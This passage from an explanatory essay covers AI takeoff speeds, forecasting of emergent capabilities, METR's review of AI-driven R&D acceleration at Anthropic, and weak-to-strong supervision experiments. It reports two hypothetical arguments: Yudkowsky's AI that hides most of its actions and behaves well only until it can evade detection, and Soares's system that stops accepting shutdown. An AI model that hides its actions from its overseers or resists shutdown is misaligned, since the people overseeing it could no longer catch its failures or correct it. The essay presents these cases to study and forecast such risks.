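*A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a comment, apparently by Christiano himself, with a simple model in which AI can fully replace human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300 and the total from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, and the total from about 101 to 200. With a little growth in human output, the total would have doubled over those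 four years, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 12.5. Total output then goes from 112.5 to 225, after rising by little more than a tenth over the preceding four years. The takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential curve throughout. The comment gives a 40–50% chance of a fast takeoff by this test, up from 30% at the time of the original post.

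Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, answered the essay line by line in a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that every powerful system will have precursors, but rejects the assumption that a precursor with 95% of the technology has close to 95% of the effect. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but none flew at a fifth of its speed.

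Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that has its own aims and can hide 95% of what it does from its operators. It would probably get caught if it acted on those aims, so it behaves well. If it could hide everything, it would no longer have that reason to wait. Its ability to hide would have improved by only a few percentage points, but its behaviour would change completely. A supervisor who judged the system by its record up to then would have seen only good behaviour.

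Events since 2021 have favoured Christiano on one part of this disagreement. Imperfect AI systems have proved extremely useful and write most of the new code at several leading labs, so it is hard to argue that AI will have little economic effect until it is fully general. This is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's point about thresholds, because he would also expect a long period of useful, well-behaved systems before one became able to escape detection.

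### Human evolution as evidence

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a threshold is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, and neither species evolved to do nuclear engineering, yet humans build reactors. He infers that a small change in the design of a mind can extend its abilities across many fields at once.

Christiano had anticipated this, arguing that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for being useful in the way an engineer would want, so their usefulness could change abruptly as a side effect of something else. AI developers will try to make each system as useful as possible, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that a sudden gain in generality is still possible despite this difference in aims, because a lab could come across a design that produces one, as evolution did.

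In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares used the same history to argue that the gain in ability would also undo the developers' control. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He expects that a system will at some point begin to perform well in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that the fit between its goals and its developers' intentions (its alignment) will not extend to those new situations.

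His reason is that training instils general capabilities more reliably than it instils the intended goals. Many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate and effective thinking, so a system trained on enough of them tends to acquire those habits and can apply them anywhere. No comparable pressure pushes its goals towards the ones its developers had in mind. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who left more descendants, and it did so through hunger and sexual desire. Once people could reason about reproduction, they still didn't make it their overriding goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it.

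Good early results could mislead a developer. Soares imagines a lab that trains its systems to accept shutdown in various games and concludes that alignment was easy. A more general system can work out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goals, and stop accepting it. Soares concedes that people who doubt this argument now may see no evidence to change their minds until it is too late. The argument is therefore hard to test, which doesn't make it false but is a reason to give it less weight than a prediction that had survived a test.

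Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the basis of the analogy with evolution. He argues that human abilities rose sharply because people began to pass on what they had learned. Almost everything an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Only genes carry over, and they change very slowly. Culture allowed each human generation to start from some of the previous generation's knowledge.

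Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI development has no comparable loss of learning to recover, because developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training a billion small ones and deleting them.

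This explains well why the human case was so extreme. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far in concluding that evolution should play no part in AI forecasts, since by that standard people would have to discard almost every historical comparison whose cause they understood. The objection is fair, but Pope's main point still holds. Human evolution shows that a sharp gain in general ability is possible, but it provides no estimate of how likely one is when developers train AI.

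Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either. He thinks one could come from AI systems contributing to AI research, or from systems that seek out the data they need to learn new skills. He expects these jumps to be smaller than the human one and expects alignment techniques mostly to survive them. In support, he lists eight techniques, including RLHF, and eleven recent technical advances, and sees no serious conflict between any of them. But many of the eleven, such as 8-bit arithmetic and training across low-memory chips, make training cheaper, which doesn't test what happens when a model becomes more capable than the people who supervise it.

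*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the dispute, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. Alignment looks more likely to keep up with capabilities if people keep correcting the system as it learns than if it learns largely by itself. The review is mostly pessimistic, but its diagnosis suggests that developers can partly influence which side turns out to be right, since they decide how much a system learns without anyone checking.

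### Where the positions stood in 2026

Early in 2026, the view that AI capability will grow gradually seemed to be prevailing. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher formerly at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, had left his job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. He says that training is expensive, that models improve fairly slowly during it, and that progress has been "extremely smooth". In January, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

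Leike, who helped launch OpenAI's superalignment programme and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, also argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. But he says they are still working in "easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability.

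Garriga-Alonso's argument depends both on smooth progress and on developers noticing failures so they can learn from them. Failures get harder to notice as a model surpasses its supervisors. "Extremely smooth" is also too generous a description of past progress, given the arrival of reasoning models. His argument is strongest for the next model or two, as long as the developer takes small steps and mistakes remain visible.

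By November, Christiano had become one of the most alarmed people in the field. In the first of three public lectures, which he and Wiblin published, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He would put the chance at about one in two if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stresses that this is a subjective judgement and that there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

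In his second lecture, he argued that AI progress had accelerated over the past year (BetaKit, 2026). His main example was mathematics, where he said AI had produced more advances in October than the field had seen in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if AI research went the same way. Machine learning research is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts more money and attention. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years.

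Christiano's urgency doesn't depend on a sudden jump, so it doesn't mean he has converted to Yudkowsky's side. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 512-fold in three years without leaving the trend. Starting from 16 hours, that would bring them to about four years of full-time work. Christiano never ruled out an abrupt takeoff either. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave it about one chance in three even when he was the leading defender of gradual progress. The two camps now disagree more about how much warning there will be than about whether the danger is near.

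### What scaling trends predict

Developers can predict the next model's pre-training loss very well. This loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and it falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, data and weights. Pope quotes the GPT-4 report, in which OpenAI says it reliably predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

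However, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the difficulty of forecasting a particular ability depends on whether existing models have begun to succeed at the task. Once scores are rising steadily, researchers can often extend the curve accurately. While every model still scores at chance, the curve is flat and does not show where it will turn upwards. An overseer who wants to know about a dangerous ability before it exists has this problem.

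Snell and colleagues found a way to get some information out of models that still fail. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear earlier, at a higher pre-training loss, and more examples move it earlier still. Their method uses this pattern to work backwards:

1. Take several saved copies of a model from different stages of its training.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different numbers of examples of the task.
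3. For each number of examples, find the pre-training loss at which scores begin to rise above chance.
4. Fit a curve to these points and extend it to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

They describe the score by

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the pre-training loss, *B* is the score at chance, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears and *A* is how quickly the score then rises. The emergence point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

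*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

The data determine *k*, *α* and *C*. If *L* is above *E*, the first term of the score is zero and the model performs at chance.

The researchers tested the method on four standard language tasks that larger open models could already do, so they could check their predictions. They predicted the emergence point to within 0.1 units of loss, sometimes using only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. On two of the tasks, abilities still emerged abruptly when the researchers scored the models by probabilities instead of right and wrong answers.

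The method has been demonstrated only over a fourfold increase in compute, so if the next model uses ten times as much compute as the last, abilities can appear well beyond that range. The method also requires examples of the task, so it cannot predict a skill that nobody has thought to test. It can still help a developer who is worried about a specific ability. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out the ability in the current model, the next model may well have it without them.

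Another approach compares many models that others have already trained. Snell and colleagues mention the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues (2024), which use correlations between model families to predict performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger collection, with about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, Zhang, Jin and colleagues drew a curve showing the score that only the best 2% of models exceeded at each level of pre-training compute. They then checked whether the next quarter's models scored below the curve.

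Scores from earlier models predicted those of newer models to within two percentage points on four of the six benchmarks. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring higher than earlier ones with the same compute. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only moderately. The test covered only levels of compute that the earlier models had already reached, so it shows how well last quarter's results predict this quarter's at the same scale, not how a much larger model will perform.

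A new training method could raise scores at every level of compute, as reasoning training did in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues say this would show up in their approach as an unusual number of new models above the curve. The approach can detect a jump soon after it happens but gives no warning beforehand.

Some newer methods do better by predicting something easier than ability, such as loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work that uses a model's loss on one set of text to predict its loss on another, at up to about twenty times the compute. Loss on a well-chosen text may track an ability, but researchers still have to establish that it does.

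Researchers have also begun to look inside models for early signs of a jump. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined five series of small public models with 70 to 410 million weights. All of them suddenly learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. An internal component that attends to the preceding token (a word or word fragment) had already strengthened one saved checkpoint earlier. All five series gained the ability at the same point, after about 2.1 billion tokens of training, probably because they shared their training settings. Each setting had only one run, so the public models could not be used to test whether the signal predicts when an individual run will gain the ability.

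This result is encouraging, but it involves a very simple ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. Nobody has identified an internal component that reliably develops before deception or hacking does. The smallest model in the study also lost much of its new ability later in training, so a test at a single stage can overestimate or underestimate a model's later ability.

### The forecasters' record

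When there is no trend to extrapolate, overseers have to rely on people's judgement. Panels of forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, so planning around their median date for any milestone would be risky. A median date also doesn't show how suddenly forecasters expect progress to come, which matters most for forecasting a jump. Two people who expect general intelligence in the same year may disagree about whether ability will climb gradually until then or rise sharply at the end.

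## Forecasting a jump from AI that does AI research

The best-known reason to expect a sharp rise in AI ability is recursive self-improvement, in which each advance in AI would speed up the research behind the next one. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers think the AI tools now common in research labs are leading to full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software. Much of the disagreement is over whether the gains from AI that is better at research outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

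### A model of the feedback loop

The standard model treats software separately from hardware. Software quality means how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. The parameter *r* is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Doubling that effort makes the software 2.8 times as good if *r* = 1.5, but only 1.6 times as good if *r* = 0.7.

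Now suppose that AI systems supply all the research labour and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, so a doubling in quality also doubles the research done each month. This determines how long the next doubling takes:

1. Doubling software quality requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.
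2. The AI researchers are now twice as productive as they were at the same point in the previous doubling.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take the following numbers of months.

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
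| 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

When *r* is below 1, AI researchers keep improving the software, but each doubling takes longer than the last (about 1.35 times as long in the example above). When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time. Taken literally, *r* = 1.5 would produce infinitely many doublings within 29 months, so something the model leaves out must slow or stop them before then.

Modeled progress is smooth, even at *r* = 1.5, but supervisors outside the lab may still experience it as a series of jumps. Suppose the developer releases a model every six months. If the first release brings one doubling in software quality, the next three bring about 1.3, 1.9 and 3.4 doublings. The fourth model's software is then about ten times as good as the third's.

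Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and more than 1 for several other kinds of software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a little over five months at the central value, 17 months at the low end of the range, and less than four months at the high end. The historical data are hard to interpret because researchers' computing power and effort were growing at the same time. The estimates make a self-sustaining acceleration plausible but are too uncertain for an overseer to plan around a single value.

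### What could break the loop

Scarce computing power for experiments could turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one. The model assumes that doubling software quality doubles research effort, but AI researchers sharing the same chips may spend much of their time waiting for results. If each doubling in quality raises effective effort by only 41%, then at *r* = 1.5 each doubling takes 1.12 times as long as the last, instead of 0.79 times.

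Tasks that are hard to automate also limit the speed-up. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times as fast. If the same tenfold-faster AI does 99% of the work, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. So a lab could see modest gains for years and then a large one as it automates the last few tasks.

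Diminishing returns may also get worse. There is presumably a limit to how good software can be on a given set of chips, and *r* must fall as developers approach it. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, even if developers come up with the ideas for it quickly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson argue that developers might find ways around both training time and the cost of experiments, and that the loop could overcome diminishing returns.

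### METR's study of Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had to judge these arguments mostly from public models and what the labs chose to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on interviews with about fifteen people and on data about training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published their findings on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

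The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version combines results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

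METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This surprised some well-informed people. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster this year, according to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how analysts calculate it. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

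The record on Epoch's public index has risen at a steady pace since September 2024. This can be consistent with METR's finding, because Epoch tracks the best released model from any company, while METR tracked only Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones. A company that starts behind its rivals and catches up will improve faster than the record does. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. So the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is much stronger than the evidence that the whole industry has.

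### Fast progress where checking is easiest

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. In research, one such task would be deciding which of several odd results deserves a month of follow-up.

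Anthropic's index, like the Epoch metrics that sped up, therefore provides the least evidence about the work that is hardest to supervise. METR acknowledges that the index could exaggerate general progress but also cites evidence that it has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

Measurement is also becoming harder on the tasks it does cover, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Two weeks after the Anthropic study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' research abilities were also rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

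### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power, but it had also been adding more before October 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current speed-up.

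If the overall rate is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is a substantial effect, but the 80% is a judgement that METR describes as very uncertain, and most of the reasoning behind it is secret.

AI's contribution to AI progress seems to have grown recently. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI still contributes mainly by assisting human researchers. It cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" in that direction.

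The feedback model therefore doesn't yet describe Anthropic, because people still supply essential labour. Even if *r* is below 1, a company can double its pace by giving researchers better tools, but the gains would begin to fade once AI had taken over the work it could do. If *r* is above 1, full automation would make progress keep getting faster.

To estimate *r* for Anthropic, outsiders would need to know how much its algorithms improved and how much research effort that took. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the full report, which ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic also redacted details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, but it is not confident in that conclusion,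 and its understanding changed several times as it received more information.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, and he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR deserves some trust because it has criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. But its finding is still one group's reading of private evidence, and METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of it.

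### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says that the median researcher in February reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the average for Mythos Preview was four times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that by October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model were reporting an average of about twelve times.

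These figures come from surveys and informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, if AI made half of the company's research work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast, which is close to what METR measured.

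In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already judged that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also asked Anthropic to say more precisely what it believed and suggested that a third party conduct such surveys.

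Controlled trials would be more convincing, but researchers have struggled to run them. An early METR study found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, so self-reports can make AI look too useful. A later METR trial could make AI look less useful than it is, because it required developers to do some tasks without AI, and they tended not to submit the tasks on which AI helped most. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take them twenty hours but AI only two (METR, 2026).

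Counts of output have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer produced per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A model may write more lines than the problem needs, and people still have to decide what is worth building.

Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. In September it put this share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is closer to what the feedback model requires, because it concerns who directs the work. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so supervisors relying on them would be trusting AI systems to judge their own growing role. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating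 it fully by the end of that year. Six months of data provide little support for a forecast that far ahead, especially if the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. Rodriguez reports that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

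Anthropic's estimates had been close to that threshold for months. Its public risk report in August said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording may have been technically accurate, but it led readers to think the acceleration was further below two than it was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

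METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's estimates in the following weeks didn't settle the question. It estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and at 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

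After METR published its results, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report "in the coming weeks" on the pace of its progress and where it stood against its safety policy. Five days later, Anthropic addressed the threshold in a filing for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's statement that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

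The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Acting on expected progress is also sensible when new safeguards take months to prepare. If Anthropic waited until it was certain that an existing model had crossed the threshold, it might have to supervise that model with safeguards built for a weaker one.

A factor of two is a poor trigger, however, when measurements are this uncertain. METR's 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, spans it. Whether a company has crossed the threshold also depends on whether it counts the whole acceleration, at 1.9 times, or only AI's share, at about 1.7. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Someone using the same numbers could reasonably say it had not quite crossed it. A developer that has to wait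 for agreement will lose much of the preparation time an early warning should give it.

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. That would lengthen a six-month development cycle by about 8%.

### Acceleration or jump

Taken alone, Anthropic's released models fit a different account, in which ability jumped once with Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at the old rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* presents Mythos as a jump of the size in its title. If it was one, AI systems doing research probably did not cause it. Anthropic said that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, and that interviews with the people involved confirmed this. It kept the details secret, so outsiders again have to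 take its word. Todd independently judged that AI assistance probably contributed too little to explain the model.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and their scores suggest a lasting acceleration because they do not fit a return to the old rate after Mythos. Including newer models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 in the Haiku card to 1.9 in METR's estimate. An overseer who looked only at released models would have had much less evidence of the change, while people inside the company were already supervising the stronger systems.

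The evidence so far supports an acceleration at Anthropic, probably caused in part by AI, but not a jump produced by AI doing its own research. The acceleration is already a problem for anyone whose next oversight method is due in two years, because two years of progress at the old pace now takes one. Whether the pace will keep rising is much less certain. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again, which would be expected if *r* were above 1, but would also happen at a lower *r* while Anthropic was still handing more of its research to AI.

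## Testing what a strong model learns from weaker labels

If capability outpaces work on new oversight methods, developers will have to rely on weak supervision, at least for a while. How much they lose by doing so depends on what a strong model can learn from partly wrong labels. In December 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team introduced a test of this in which a small model supervises a large one. Most later work follows the same procedure. The models from that experiment are long out of date, so their exact scores matter less than how the results changed as the capability gap widened.

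### The procedure

The researchers start with a set of questions whose correct answers (the ground truth) they know, and split it in half.

1. They fine-tune a small model on the first half, using the correct labels. This model becomes the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labels the second half and makes some mistakes.
3. They fine-tune a large model on those labels without showing it the correct ones.
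4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect supervision.
5. They score all three models on new questions.

The large model could learn to copy its supervisor, including its mistakes, because the training rewards that. OpenAI hoped it would do better, since a large model has already learned a lot about most tasks in pre-training and may only need the labels to indicate which task people want done.

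The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance).

A PGR of 0 means the large model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right and the large model would get 90% with correct labels. If the large model gets 75% with weak labels, it has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5 and the shortfall is 15 points.

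Now suppose a capability jump raises the ceiling to 98% while the supervisor stays at 60% and the PGR at 0.5. The new model scores 79%, and the shortfall grows to 19 points. In general,

shortfall = (1 − PGR) × (strong ceiling − weak performance).

The PGR would have to rise to about 0.61 just to keep the shortfall at 15 points. The scores alone show an improvement from 75% to 79%, but the shortfall grows to 19 points. The old model made 25 mistakes per hundred questions when it could have made 10, and the new one makes 21 when it could make 2.

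The same thing happens in real results. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used two supervisors to train Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. On CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension and common sense, the weaker supervisor scored 67% and the stronger one 79%. Plain fine-tuning recovered 21% of the gap in both cases, but the remaining shortfall was about 18 points with the weaker supervisor and about 8 with the stronger one.

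### What happened as the gap widened

OpenAI used pre-trained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The researchers tested them on three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was finding the best next move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, which meant predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person had preferred, as the reward model does in RLHF.

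When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the performance gap between them. Results were worse on the other tasks, and a wider gap affected each of them differently.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | When the strong model grows and the supervisor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest models | The share rises |
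| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% across small gaps | The share falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | The share stays roughly constant |

The last column most closely matches a capability jump. In chess, a stronger model widens the gap and recovers a smaller share of it, so the shortfall grows for both reasons. In reward modelling, the shortfall grows in proportion to the gap. Language tasks are more encouraging, but the shortfall still shrinks only if the recovered share rises quickly enough.

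Using a weaker supervisor, which also widens the gap, lowered the recovered share on language tasks as well as in chess. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports a similar result for a newer method that trains models on preferences. Supervisors with 7 billion weights improved a model of the same size considerably more than supervisors with 1.5 billion did. Hurried human review could have the same effect as a weaker supervisor.

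Reward modelling is the task closest to what labs do with human judgements, so its poor result is the most worrying of the three. OpenAI concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, but could not explain why reward modelling did so much worse than the language tasks. Results improved when the researchers first trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations and answers, ignoring which answers people had preferred. This raised the ceiling, and the recovered share rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points even when measured against the higher ceiling.

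They did not train a language model against these reward models. Doing so might have exposed errors that an accuracy test on ordinary answers would miss.

In the chess experiments, when the supervisor was much weaker than the strong model, fine-tuning on its labels sometimes made the strong model find the best move less often than before. PGR can hide this decline because it compares the trained model with its supervisor, not with the strong model before fine-tuning.

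In reward modelling, the size of the gap also affected training. The strong model usually kept improving throughout when the gap was small, but when it was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the model had seen every training example once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. On the language tasks, stopping when the model agreed most with held-out weak labels achieved only about a third of the possible gain. Someone who measured only the model's agreement with its supervisor could easily miss the decline.

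### Letting the model disagree

To stop the strong model from copying mistakes, OpenAI changed the training target so that the model could hold on to its own answer when it disagreed with the label. The researchers called the addition an auxiliary confidence loss. For yes-or-no questions it works as follows:

1. The strong model estimates the probability that each answer is "yes".
2. The training program turns these estimates into firm answers. In each batch of questions, the half with the highest probabilities count as "yes" and the other half as "no".
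3. It mixes the firm answer with the weak label: target = (1 − *α*) × weak label + *α* × the model's own firm answer.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to bring its estimate closer to the target.

The weight *α* rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so the model learns mainly from the supervisor at first. Its final value is 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the strong model's own firm answer is "yes", which counts as 1. With *α* at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Plain fine-tuning would push the model towards 0.3, and so towards "no".

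The effect was largest with the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, where the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. It was also nearly 80% when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4. According to OpenAI's announcement, the resulting model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the remaining fifth of the performance gap amounted to more than a generation of models.

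The confidence loss increases a model's confidence in its own predictions, so it helps only if those predictions are mostly right. For smaller strong models, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Lang and colleagues found a clearer failure on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, Qwen-14B trained with the confidence loss reached 62% accuracy, below GPT-2's own 65%. The method also requires a known proportion of "yes" answers and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't transfer easily to writing a program or a proof.

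EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models. It used labels from a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion weights to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, on the original language datasets and a few more. On four of the 25 datasets, every model was almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. On each of the other 21, the strong model outperformed its supervisor. This is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on anything specific to OpenAI's models.

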